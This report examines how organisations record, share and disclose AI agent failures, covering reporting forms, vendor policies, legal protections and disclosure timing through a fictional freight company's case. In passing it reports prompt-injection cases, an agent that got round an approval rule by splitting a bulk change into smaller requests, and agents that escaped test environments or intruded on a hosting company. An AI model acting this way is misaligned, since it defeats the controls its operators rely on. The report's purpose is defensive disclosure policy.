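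The researchers' remedy is a common form, also called FLARE-AI. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the form stops the submission and directs them to the proper authorities. The other two answers sort the report into one of four types (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard) and determine which further questions appear. Marlow would answer no to the question about harm, but would have to think about the one on bad intent, because someone could deliberately put misleading advice on a web page.

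A reporter can fill in up to 30 fields, of which only six are compulsory. Optional fields include steps for reproducing the flaw, statistical measures, and a session identifier that a developer can use to find its own logs. The system produces a file that software can read, and by default the reporter downloads it. To distribute it more widely, the reporter can select recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases, and the system suggests suitable ones based on the model and type of flaw. It can also convert the file into the formats that CVE, AVID, CERT and CISA use, so the reporter doesn't have to fill in a separate form for each.

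The paper's sample report describes how someone extracted part of the internal weights of OpenAI models through the public interface. That case suits the form well because it has one developer and a repeatable method. Marlow's case would fit less easily because the sample has no field for an account's permissions or for controls that held. Marlow would have to put its most useful findings into free text or an attachment.

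It is unknown whether the form will increase reporting or speed up repairs, and the researchers leave measuring reporting rates and response times to future work. So far they have tested prototypes with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had found earlier. The form's designers have also corrected points of confusion. They caution that the form doesn't by itself satisfy a legal duty to report to a regulator.

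### What vendors exclude

A form that reaches the right company achieves little if the company rejects that kind of report. Only 18% of the 264 vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* mention AI issues in their disclosure policies. These policies mostly accept reports of failures that resemble conventional security breaches. Nine accept reports of unauthorised access to data, and none excludes them. Ten accept and four refuse reports of prompt injection, in which instructions in the material an AI system reads redirect the system.

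Vendors are much less receptive to reports of problems in a model's behaviour. Eight exclude jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its rules, and three accept them. Six exclude hallucinations, or invented claims, and one accepts them. Ten accept harmful or insecure output and twelve exclude it. The numbers are small, but the stated reasons matter for a case like Marlow's. Eight vendors cite too little demonstrable impact, seven say the behaviour is expected, and five exclude failures they can't reproduce. Meta's wording is "cannot consistently be reproduced". OpenAI argues that problems in a model's behaviour can't be fixed directly the way a software bug can.

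Requiring reproducibility makes some sense, because staff who cannot reproduce a reported failure have no easy way to tell a rare fault from a mistaken report. Marlow's record would fail a strict version of the requirement, since the agent behaved properly in 14 of 20 runs. A vendor could instead ask for the number of runs and failures, which its staff could check by repeating the test enough times.

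Published policies are an imperfect guide to what vendors do. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has patched AI vulnerabilities although its policy does not mention them. OpenAI, GitHub and several others direct AI issues to a separate channel that pays no reward, and the rules of private, invitation-only programmes were not available to the study. The study also notes that many applications run on another company's model, so a person reporting a finding about an agent may not know which of the two companies should receive it.

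### What STIX, CVE and ATLAS can carry

Among the established formats, CVE describes each software flaw in ordinary language, and STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) breaks such a description into parts that software can process. *Evaluating Open-Weight LLMs for Generating Structured Threat Information for Autonomous Vehicle Vulnerabilities* (2026) illustrates both with a flaw that exposed the data of people using Skoda's connected-car service. The CVE record describes the flaw in a sentence. The STIX version has separate entries for the manufacturer, the service, the flaw, the attack pattern, an indicator and the attacker. Links between the entries show how they are related, for example that the attacker exploits the flaw.

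Marlow could describe its booking system in STIX, but it has no attacker, attack pattern or indicator to connect to the system. It could mention the six failures in a free-text description, but another company's software would then have no standard way to compare them with that company's own failures.

Even when an agent failure qualifies for a CVE number, the record may explain little. EchoLeak, a Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability with a CVE entry, allowed a malicious email to make the assistant reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information why the model had complied or whether Microsoft's repair was adequate. They would have needed the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the history of changes to Copilot's defences. The record identified the flaw, and customers could learn that Microsoft had dealt with it, but another developer could not have used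 the record to test a similar assistant.

*FLARE-AI* adds that models have no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. Hosted AI services also change without a version number that customers can see, and outsiders may be unable to reproduce a fault after it is repaired. AVID, a CVE-like database for AI, doesn't fill the gap. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 40 public vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023, and notes that AVID covers the development of AI systems but not their operation.

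MITRE's ATLAS catalogues attackers' aims and techniques against AI, with case studies that describe attacks in those terms. A security team can use it to plan tests or to describe an attack in words that other teams will recognise. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks, for gaps in its coverage of how agents work together, and for not prescribing controls. Cisco has a reason to emphasise these gaps because it is promoting its own framework. The point about controls still matters, because a reader could learn from ATLAS how an attack proceeded without learning which safeguard to install.

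MITRE also runs an AI incident-sharing scheme. Its 53-field form allows much more detail, and the scheme accepts incidents involving any vendor's system. However, it concentrates on attacks, and Pustozerova and colleagues say it covers AI systems in general rather than agents. They conclude that no security reporting standard for agents exists yet.

The older formats work because an address, a product version or an attack technique stays much the same from one organisation to the next. Marlow's failure is expressed as a frequency, which holds only for a particular model with particular instructions, permissions and outside content. To record it, a format would need the number of runs, the number of failures and all of those conditions. The scheme proposed by Pustozerova and colleagues includes most of the conditions, but it describes the course of a single incident and has no entry for how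 often the failure recurs. The common form in *FLARE-AI* has a field for prevalence, but the entry in the sample report is "uncommon", which could mean one run in ten or one in ten thousand.

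## Why organisations withhold failures, and what protects those who report

Marlow Freight would spend staff time producing its record of the booking near miss, and other companies would get most of the benefit. A record takes c days of staff time to produce and is worth b days to a company that receives it. In this illustration, c is 2 and b is 5.

A competitor, Alder Parcels (also fictional), has its own agent failure to report. The table shows each company's gain, measured in days of work.

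| | Alder reports | Alder withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Marlow reports** | Each gains b − c (3 days) | Marlow loses c (2 days); Alder gains b (5 days) |
| **Marlow withholds** | Marlow gains b (5 days); Alder loses c (2 days) | Neither gains anything |

Suppose reporting a failure takes a company two days and saves every other company five. Whether or not Alder reports, Marlow is two days better off withholding, and the same is true for Alder. Both therefore withhold and gain nothing, although each would have gained three days if both had reported. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. More time is wasted as more companies join. Among forty companies, a report that takes Marlow two days would save the other 39 a total of 195 days, but Marlow would still receive none of that benefit.

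### What two economic models found

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, reached a similar result without assuming that a report costs anything to write. In their model, two firms each choose how much to spend on security and what fraction of the resulting knowledge to share. Each firm tries to minimise P(x, θy)·L + x, where x is its own spending, y is its partner's spending, θ is the fraction the partner shares, L is the loss from a breach and P is the chance of one.

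An example with invented numbers shows how this works in the simplest case, where shared knowledge replaces a firm's own spending. Suppose each of two firms would spend 10 alone. If each shares half of what it learns, each needs to spend only about 6.7, because its own 6.7 plus half of its partner's 6.7 is 10. If one firm then stops sharing, its partner goes back to spending 10. The firm that withholds still receives half of that, so its own spending falls from 6.7 to 5. If the partner stops sharing too, both firms spend 10 again.

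When a firm shares, its partner can spend less on security and then has less knowledge to share in return. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms left to choose will share nothing. In their model, however, a firm whose partner shares nothing is indifferent about sharing, so some small cost of reporting, such as c, is needed to make it prefer not to share.

If somebody could enforce sharing for free, both firms' total costs would fall in every version of the model, but their security might not improve. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that receives information cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than the extra risk costs it. The model leaves out harm to anyone else, such as the people whose data the firm holds.

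Gordon and colleagues propose charging each member of an exchange for its partner's actual losses and paying it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected under full sharing. A firm that withheld information would then bear the whole cost of doing so. But the exchange would need to know how much each member stands to lose and how likely it is to suffer a breach, which is much of what members are reluctant to disclose. As evidence that the incentives were missing in practice, they cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents notified nobody after an incident and fewer than 10% notified an ISAC. The survey is old, and those figures don't show why companies kept quiet.

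Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by including customers in their model. Two competing firms choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set prices. Sharing is risky because a leak can drive customers away. They cite NGSS, a security firm that broke off relations with the reporting centre CERT in 2003, claiming that CERT had passed NGSS's findings to third parties. But sharing also makes customers more confident in both firms' products. In equilibrium, firms share some of their information voluntarily, and when one shares more, so does the other. Larger firms share more, as do firms whose products are close substitutes.

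These results depend on the assumption that the first small amount of sharing brings in more than it risks. If one firm's sharing reduces demand for the other's product, the model predicts no sharing. It isn't obvious which case AI companies are in. A customer who reads OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face intrusion might trust agents more because a developer is looking for failures, or might buy fewer agents from anyone.

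### Repeated dealings and conditional access

Marlow and Alder will probably both have more failures to report. Suppose they face the same choice every quarter, and each keeps reporting until the other withholds, after which neither reports again. Marlow gains b − c every quarter if it keeps reporting, but only b once and nothing afterwards if it withholds. Let d be the weight Marlow gives to the next quarter relative to this one, which is lower if Marlow is impatient or expects the arrangement to end. Reporting every quarter is worth (b − c)/(1 − d), which is at least b whenever d is at least c/b. With the numbers above, that threshold is 0.4, so even a fairly impatient company would report.

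However, Alder has to notice when Marlow withholds something, and a company that reports nothing may have had no failures that quarter. If Alder has a probability q of finding out each quarter, the threshold becomes c/(c + q(b − c)). When q is 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.4 to about 0.87. Even above the threshold, both companies can keep withholding failures, because neither gains by being the only one to report.

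An exchange can also change the payoffs by giving records only to members that contribute. Marlow then gains nothing by withholding and b − c by reporting, as long as other members report too. The first contributor to an empty exchange still loses c and receives no records, so the founding members would need to commit together. Someone would have to judge the quality of contributions, or a member could get access with a notice as uninformative as Marlow's first one. The rule would also shut out small companies that have no failures to report yet, although they may need the records most.

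### Lawsuits, regulators, contracts and antitrust law

Staff time may be the smallest part of c. Marlow's record of the payroll incident would state that an administrator copied the wrong permissions and that the alert went to a mailbox nobody was reading. That would be strong evidence for an employee who sued because the agent had read their salary. In a US lawsuit, the employee's lawyers can demand relevant documents, a process called discovery, and a record that Marlow has already sent to forty companies is easy to request.

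A regulator could use the same record to open an investigation. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) notes that US state breach-notification laws require companies to disclose only limited information. A company that shares a full technical account therefore reveals facts that the regulator might never have received. Journalists or competitors may also try to obtain the account through a public-records request if the company sends it to a government agency.

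Contracts can forbid disclosure. Marlow's agreement with its model supplier may treat the supplier's settings and logs as confidential, though another company needs them to repeat the test. A testing firm that works for several competing developers has the same problem with each. The parties can solve this by writing an exception for security notices into the contract before anything goes wrong.

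Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing a description of a failed approval rule is unlikely to do that, and in 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The risk is that developers comparing failures could also reveal release dates or costs, or agree to stop using a particular testing firm. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, part of the firms' gain from sharing comes from weaker price competition, which is a theoretical reason for suspicion.

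### Findings that nobody writes down

These fears affect a record long before anyone decides whether to share it. Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators, about what happens after a cyberattack. Lawyers often run the response, partly because two legal rules may protect the findings of investigators hired by a lawyer. Attorney-client privilege keeps communications made for legal advice out of court, and work-product immunity covers documents prepared because a lawsuit is likely. The security company CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

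Lawyers told the researchers that, to keep that protection, they limit who sees the findings and often refuse to give written material to insurers, regulators or the police. Many also tell investigators not to write a final report. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report less than 5% of the time, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". One lawyer recalled receiving a written report about 75% of the time before 2020 and at most 25% of the time since.

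After a 2020 decision concerning the bank Capital One, lawyers became less confident that courts would treat forensic firms' reports as legally privileged. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) summarises advice from two lawyers at the law firm Greenberg Traurig, who list that case and three later ones up to 2023. They recommend assuming that privilege will not cover communications with a forensic firm.

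Where lawyers do allow a report, they remove the parts that another organisation would most want. Several objected to written recommendations. One warned that if a report lists nine repairs and the client makes only three, a later attack might exploit one of the six weaknesses left unrepaired. Investigators also described pressure not to call a server vulnerable. In Marlow's record, the lawyers would keep the sequence of events but remove the control failures and the planned repairs.

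Giving advice only by phone also hurts the company that suffered the attack. Investigators said its technical staff couldn't check their progress against advice they didn't have in writing, or use it to argue for a bigger budget. One said he would not read 7,000 network addresses aloud. Many lawyers said spoken advice was enough, though some disagreed. Investigators also complained that lawyers garbled the advice when they passed it on.

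Lawyers were more willing to ask for a full report when the company's defences had been strong or when nobody had been harmed. A pool of written reports would therefore contain too many well-defended companies and too few of the failures others could learn most from. The same tendency is encouraging for near misses, because Marlow's lawyer would probably object less to a record of the 340 bookings that the approval rule saved than to one about the payroll system.

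The interviews establish that these practices exist and why lawyers follow them, but people's recollections can't show how common they are across the industry. Most of the quoted interviews took place in January 2022 and concern conventional attacks on US companies. *Lessons Lost*, by Woods, Böhme and colleagues, draws on 69 expert interviews about how insurers and lawyers influence incident response, but it shares three authors with the first study, so it isn't independent confirmation. OpenAI's August 2026 report lists the company's own failed controls, which shows that a company will sometimes put its failures in writing despite obvious legal risk.

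Schwarcz and colleagues propose a legal privilege for incident investigations, whether or not a lawyer runs them. In exchange, companies would have to disclose specific forensic evidence. According to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022), companies could not waive the privilege, and it would not cover security measures taken before the incident. Ordinarily, a company risks losing privilege over a document by showing it to outsiders. Under the proposal, Marlow could send its findings to Alder without making them available to a future opponent in court, but the payroll permissions would remain open to scrutiny.

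### What the 2015 Act protects

The main US protection for sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers two kinds of information. A *cyber threat indicator* is information needed to describe a threat, including a security vulnerability or a way of defeating a control. A *defensive measure* is an action or technique that detects, prevents or reduces a threat or vulnerability. Companies may share either kind with the government or each other after removing personal information they know is unrelated to the threat.

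| Obstacle | What the Act does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Blocks claims over the act of sharing | Claims over the failure itself |
| Regulators | Limits enforcement based on what a company shares with the federal government | Enforcement based on facts found another way |
| Public-records requests | Exempts the shared information | Requests for other documents about the incident |
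| Loss of privilege | Preserves it when a company shares with the federal government | Possible loss when it shares with another company |
| Contracts | Leaves them as they are | Confidentiality clauses |
| Antitrust law | Exempts exchanges of indicators and defensive measures for security purposes | Price-fixing, boycotts and exchanges of business plans |

The limit on the Act's protection from lawsuits matters most for security evidence. The Act protects Marlow from claims about sharing information, which are the main legal danger when it shares the address of a server that attacked it. But if Marlow shares a description of its own mistakes, the danger is a claim about those mistakes, and the Act gives it no immunity from one.

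Congress wrote the Act to last ten years, and since that term ended on 30 September 2025 it has depended on short extensions. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The renewal that President Trump signed on 3 February was retroactive to the original expiry date, as Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains. In early December 2026 the Act was still in force under the latest stopgap, which keeps the protections in place until 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

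A longer renewal has support from both parties. *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and wants the law to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The House has passed a version of the annual defence bill that would bypass his committee and extend the Act through 2035. On 3 December the Senate majority leader was still negotiating a package that might include the defence bill, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026).

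If the Act lapsed again, companies would still be protected for what they had already shared. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, explained when the Act first expired that its protections continued to apply to earlier exchanges. But a company deciding whether to share a new record during a lapse would have to guess whether Congress would again make the renewal retroactive.

### Does the Act reach AI failures?

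The Act covers some of these failures. It defines a security vulnerability as an attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. Marlow's booking agent once avoided the approval rule by splitting a bulk change into smaller requests, and a record of that weakness fits the definition quite well. The payroll incident fits less easily because Marlow's agent had permission to open the payroll system, so it is debatable whether it defeated any control. The 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering is even further from the definition, since the fault did not involve breaking into a system or protecting one.

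Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange intelligence, told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what is needed for AI. He would still like Congress to add others, such as one for distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. A legal guide on Mondaq is more cautious. It advises companies to consult a lawyer if unsure whether the Act covers their work with Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI, or with similar schemes. It suggests contract terms as a possible fallback. A contract can bind the members of an exchange to confidentiality, but it can't stop an outsider from suing or give competitors an antitrust exemption.

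AI developers have no clear antitrust exemption for sharing safety information in general. Two developers can probably rely on the 2015 Act if they compare how their agents escaped a test environment, but probably not if they compare how often their models give dangerous advice. In the second case, they would have to rely on the general rule that antitrust law forbids only unreasonable restraints of trade. That rule may well be enough to protect an exchange of test results. Relying on it is riskier when developers agree to delay a release until everyone has fixed a fault, because such an agreement restricts what they sell.

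The proposals in Congress mostly extend the current exemption. Senator Gary Peters has sponsored one bill that would renew the Act unchanged and another that would also have protected sharing during the 2025 lapse. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the House defence bill would add definitions of AI and critical infrastructure and address the use of AI for cybersecurity. As Roll Call and MeriTalk describe them, none of these bills would create a separate antitrust exemption for AI developers. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends a sharing centre for developers and national security agencies, but founding one would not by itself change what antitrust law allows its members to agree to.

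### How aviation protects people who report

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Some weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System soon afterwards.

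Suppose a pilot misreads a clearance and climbs 500 feet above her assigned altitude, but no one is hurt. She can report the mistake to NASA without asking her airline. NASA has no power to punish her, although the FAA pays for the reporting system. Analysts with aviation experience read her report and may call her for more detail. Air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and dispatchers can also file reports.

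NASA then date-stamps the part of the form that carries her name, returns it to her and keeps no copy. The date stamp is her only proof that she filed a report. NASA also removes or generalises dates, times and other details that could identify her.

Federal aviation rules prohibit the FAA from using the report to punish her. The FAA might still learn about the climb from radar. In that case it can record a violation, but under its long-standing policy it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets these conditions:

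- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The event involved no crime or accident and did not show that she was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She sent the report within ten days of the event, or of learning that she had broken a rule.

NASA passes reports of accidents or crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. It uses the other reports to build a public database that anyone can search, publish a monthly newsletter with lessons from selected reports, and send alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can correct them.

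In Axios's *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, Justin Boitano of Nvidia says the proposed SAFE exchange follows NASA's reporting system, and he compares an agent's logs to an aircraft's flight recorder. These are separate parts of aviation safety. Investigators use flight recorders mainly after accidents, whereas NASA's system excludes accidents and relies on people's own accounts of events that would often leave no other trace.

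### Conditions that AI companies lack

Immunity is valuable to pilots because the FAA can take away their licences and can also promise not to. No single regulator has that power over AI companies. These companies fear lawsuits from customers and victims at least as much as fines, and no agency can waive victims' right to sue. Congress could limit such claims by law, but SAFE can't because it is a private body, and its draft has no safe harbour.

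AI developers are also much easier to identify than pilots. A report about an unnamed pilot who climbed too high could describe thousands of people, but only a handful of developers would fit a report about agents entering a company that hosts AI models. After July 2026, most readers would guess which developer it was. Removing names would protect freight companies with faulty agents better than the largest developers, because freight companies would be harder to identify.

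NASA's system also lets individuals report directly. With a confidential outside channel, an engineer on the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' behaviour in May 2026 could have reported it without waiting for the company's leaders to see that it mattered. But she would have risked losing her job and breaching her confidentiality agreement, and would have needed protection from her employer as well as from the state.

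Copying the aviation rules exactly would still leave the worst AI incidents unprotected. Marlow's blocked bookings would qualify as a near miss. The intrusion at Hugging Face would probably count as an accident, and someone would have to decide whether OpenAI's failure to stop the test after June's alert was inadvertent. Excluding serious harm is defensible, because a safe harbour that covered it would take away victims' claims and weaken companies' reasons to prevent such harm.

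### Sharing without immunity

Security teams share a lot without such a guarantee. Julien Soriano, a deputy security chief at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE had met "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Daniel has seen little change in sharing since the 2015 Act lost its long-term authority, although he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged some organisations from starting.

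The lapses of 2025 and 2026 are a weak test of whether legal protection matters. They were short, companies could reasonably expect Congress to renew the Act, and the February renewal covered the gap. Members of an alliance like Daniel's also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes sharing worthwhile even without legal protection. And much of what they exchange describes attackers, so it reveals little about the sharer's mistakes.

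The AI incidents of 2026 are closer to the kind of sharing that SAFE needs, and companies handled them differently. Anthropic published its three intrusions within days of finding them, without immunity. Google waited until a newspaper called, but it said its cases did not warrant disclosure and did not cite fear of a lawsuit. A safe harbour might not have changed that decision, but a rule making those intrusions reportable would have.

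## Deciding who sees a finding, and when

When Marlow Freight recreated its booking near miss on a test system, the agent once got round the approval rule by splitting a bulk change into small requests. Other companies with a similar rule would want to know about this, but so would anyone hoping to disrupt freight bookings, who could put misleading advice on a web page for agents to read.

Suppose the rule came with the booking software. If Marlow told only the software's maker, it would reveal the least, but other customers would stay exposed until the maker repaired the rule. If it also told a closed group of freight companies, only the companies in that group could protect themselves. If it published the finding, everyone could read it, including attackers.

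Telling only the right people about a flaw is difficult. In LSE Business Review, the information systems researchers Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra point out that it is often unclear who those people are, and that a secret is hard to keep once anyone else knows it. Repairs also take time to reach every system, and some attackers may already have found the flaw.

### Releasing a finding in stages

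Coordinated vulnerability disclosure widens the audience step by step:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker, and they agree on a date for publication. Waits of 45 or 90 days are common.
2. The maker confirms the flaw and works on a repair. A coordinator such as CERT may bring in other makers whose products have the same flaw.
3. The maker or coordinator may warn a closed group early, often with a temporary workaround.
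4. The maker releases the repair, and the finder publishes a description.
5. The finder may hold back the exact method of attack until customers have had time to install the repair.

If the maker misses the deadline, the finder can publish anyway, so the maker has a reason not to stall. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents an economic model of this choice in which the wait affects both the speed and the quality of the repair. A maker given a year may put the work off, while one given a week may ship a repair that fails. SAFE's draft also includes publication deadlines.

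At each stage, the sender has to tell recipients how widely they may share the finding. Many security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) for this. A British government security centre created it in 1999, according to SecurityWeek, and FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, released the current version in August 2022. The audiences below come from CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*.

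| Label | Who may see the information | What Marlow might send |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people taking part in the exchange | The exact advice and requests that got past the rule, for two engineers at the software's maker |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation | A full record for the maker's repair team |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients | A warning that the maker can pass to its customers |
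| TLP:GREEN | The community | A test for split requests, for other freight companies |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The public account |

FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels, with AMBER+STRICT as a narrower form of AMBER. A recipient needs the source's explicit permission to share more widely than the label allows. Nothing technical stops a recipient from ignoring the label, so the system depends on trust. A strict label can also hinder a repair. If Marlow marks everything RED, the two engineers can't show it to the colleagues who would have to change the code. The labels don't set dates, so Marlow would have to add one, such as "GREEN until 1 March, then CLEAR".

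### Swire's model

Computer security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, whereas a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. The law professor Peter Swire tried to work out when each is right. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, which gives four cases:

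| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the information is already easy to find | Open source: outsiders find flaws and improve the defence |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell defenders, but try to keep it from attackers |

A finding such as Marlow's usually belongs in the information-sharing case, but Marlow can sometimes move part of it out. For example, Marlow could publish advice to check whether an agent can avoid an approval limit by splitting its requests. This gives defenders something to test without helping attackers much. The help page that triggered the agent's behaviour is more useful to an attacker, so Marlow could share it only with the closed group.

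Secrecy is less effective when attackers can try repeatedly. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an earlier draft by Swire (2001), gives the example of a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. It may catch the first trespasser, but others soon learn to walk round it. Attackers can easily probe firewalls, mass-market software and encryption many times, so hidden weaknesses there seldom stay hidden. Much the same is true of an AI agent that anyone can message.

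Swire makes an exception for surveillance. A trespasser who falls into a pit learns where it is, but he can walk past a hidden camera many times without noticing it. Marlow's approval rule is like the pit, because every refusal reveals it. A monitor that silently checks for unusual requests is more like the camera, so Marlow should be slower to publish what triggers the monitor's alerts than to publish its approval limit.

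According to Swire, people who favour openness assume that disclosure barely helps attackers, leads to better-designed defences and spreads those defences to others. If one of these assumptions fails, secrecy may be better. Secrecy suits an army, which can identify its own side and order everyone on it to adopt a new defence. Openness does better when there are many users and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or order them to act, which is a fair description of the companies that use AI agents.

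The model is harder to apply when attackers already know some of the information. Swire compares the open-source view to the theory that share prices already reflect everything anyone knows. Shostack + Friends Blog (2004) disputes the comparison and suggests three markets for security information, one public, one restricted (such as an ISAC) and one underground. On this view, attackers need only enough information to attack, which is much less than everything. An exchange could look for signs that attackers already have enough by asking members whether their logs show attempts to use the weakness.

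### What happened after publication

One argument for publishing early is that it puts pressure on the maker to fix the flaw. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang concluded that publication speeds up patching. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-analyses their data, which cover 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, public flaws took longer to patch than flaws known only to the maker. The post suggests that finders report the most dangerous flaws privately and makers fix those first, so a simple comparison could be misleading.

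To allow for severity, the post fits a statistical model to 2,242 records. It concludes that patches take 35% longer under private disclosure, or 63% longer in a later version, though it calls the quality of the first model very poor. The post appears to have the direction of the 35% effect backwards. This kind of model estimates how likely an unpatched flaw is to be patched at any given moment, so the positive result it reports means faster patches under private disclosure. By the post's printed estimates, a privately disclosed flaw of average severity was about 2.8 times as likely as a publicly disclosed one to be patched at any given moment in 2001, 1.4 times as likely in 2002, and only 0.7 times as likely in 2003. Only the 2003 estimate fits the idea that publicity speeds up repairs, so the re-analysis is weak support for publishing early.

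The evidence on what attackers do is better. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure* (2006), which Arora also worked on, argues that the best policy depends critically on how disclosure and patching change the frequency of attacks. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws that finders immediately published in full with flaws that they first disclosed to a limited group. The researchers used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's summary of the study, and the researchers matched them to a national database of flaws. They used separate models for the spread of attacks, the risk of a first attack on any given day, and the number of attacks.

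After full disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more firms. The total number of attacks was about the same, because they also ended sooner. An earlier version, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found a slight fall in the total. In LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra infer that publication also made defenders act faster, so attackers gave up and moved on to other flaws. They don't think the results prove that limited disclosure is better.

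Their explanation is plausible, but an alert shows only that a system detected what looked like an attack, not whether the attack succeeded. A thousand attempts do much less damage against firms that have installed a patch than against firms that haven't. The study therefore can't show which policy led to fewer break-ins. Finders also chose how to disclose each flaw, so the two groups may have differed in ways the database doesn't record.

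Full disclosure had a bigger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may deliberately target such periods because security staff have too much to do. This could matter more now that AI finds flaws so quickly. According to the legal guide on Mondaq, known flaws may outpace the resources for repairing them, a problem that Gold Eagle is meant to ease. If attackers still behave as they did in 2007, publishing a finding in a busy month is riskier than publishing it in a quiet one.

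### When publication beats a closed notice

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose 200 organisations have the same weakness, and each one that doesn't repair it has a 4% chance of suffering a successful attack. If nobody tells them about it, about eight will be successfully attacked. If a closed notice leads 50 of them to repair it, 150 remain exposed and the expected number of successful attacks falls to six.

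Publication would reach all 200 organisations but would also reveal the weakness to attackers. Suppose it raises the chance of a successful attack on each unrepaired organisation to 12%. If R organisations make the repair, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.12 × (200 − R), which is below six only if R is more than 150. Publication therefore does better than the closed notice only if it leads more than three times as many organisations to make the repair.

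That threshold depends heavily on what attackers already know. If publication would raise the chance only to 6%, more than 100 repairs would be enough. The threshold also depends on how many organisations would make the repair after a notice to the closed group. If 120 did, the expected number of attacks would be 3.2, and publication would need to lead to at least 174 repairs to bring it lower.

Marlow could also tell the 50 members first and publish once they have made the repair. Publication would then have to lead more than 100 of the other 150 to make it too. The total is the same as before, but the members are safe by the time attackers read about the weakness. But if the members need two months to make the repair, the other 150 get no warning during that time.

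Publication can also be unfair even when it lowers the expected number of attacks. If 160 organisations repair after publication, that number falls to 4.8, but each of the 40 that don't repair has three times the risk it had before. These 40 may be small companies without security staff. Ransbotham and Mitra similarly say that disclosure in general may do the most harm to weaker, poorer or less sophisticated groups.

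### Applying this to AI failures

Coordinated disclosure includes a waiting period on the assumption that somebody can produce a repair, but a failure in a model's behaviour may have no quick repair. Suppose only 30 of the 200 organisations could act on the finding, however they heard about it. A closed notice would leave 6.8 expected attacks, compared with 20.4 for publication. Waiting 90 days wouldn't help if the model's developer still had no repair by then.

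But "no repair" often means that the developer can't correct the model, and a customer may still be able to limit the damage. Marlow can cap the number of shipments its agent changes in a day without anyone retraining the model. The finder should therefore ask how many organisations could use such a workaround before choosing an audience. Nearly all of them may be able to, even when no developer can correct the model.

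Some failures carry over from one model to another. *FLARE-AI* calls these universal flaws and notes that a finder has to report them to each affected developer separately. A closed group could save the finder that work if it included the right developers, but their customers could number in the thousands, too many to keep a secret. These failures are also more useful to an attacker, who could try one method against many products.

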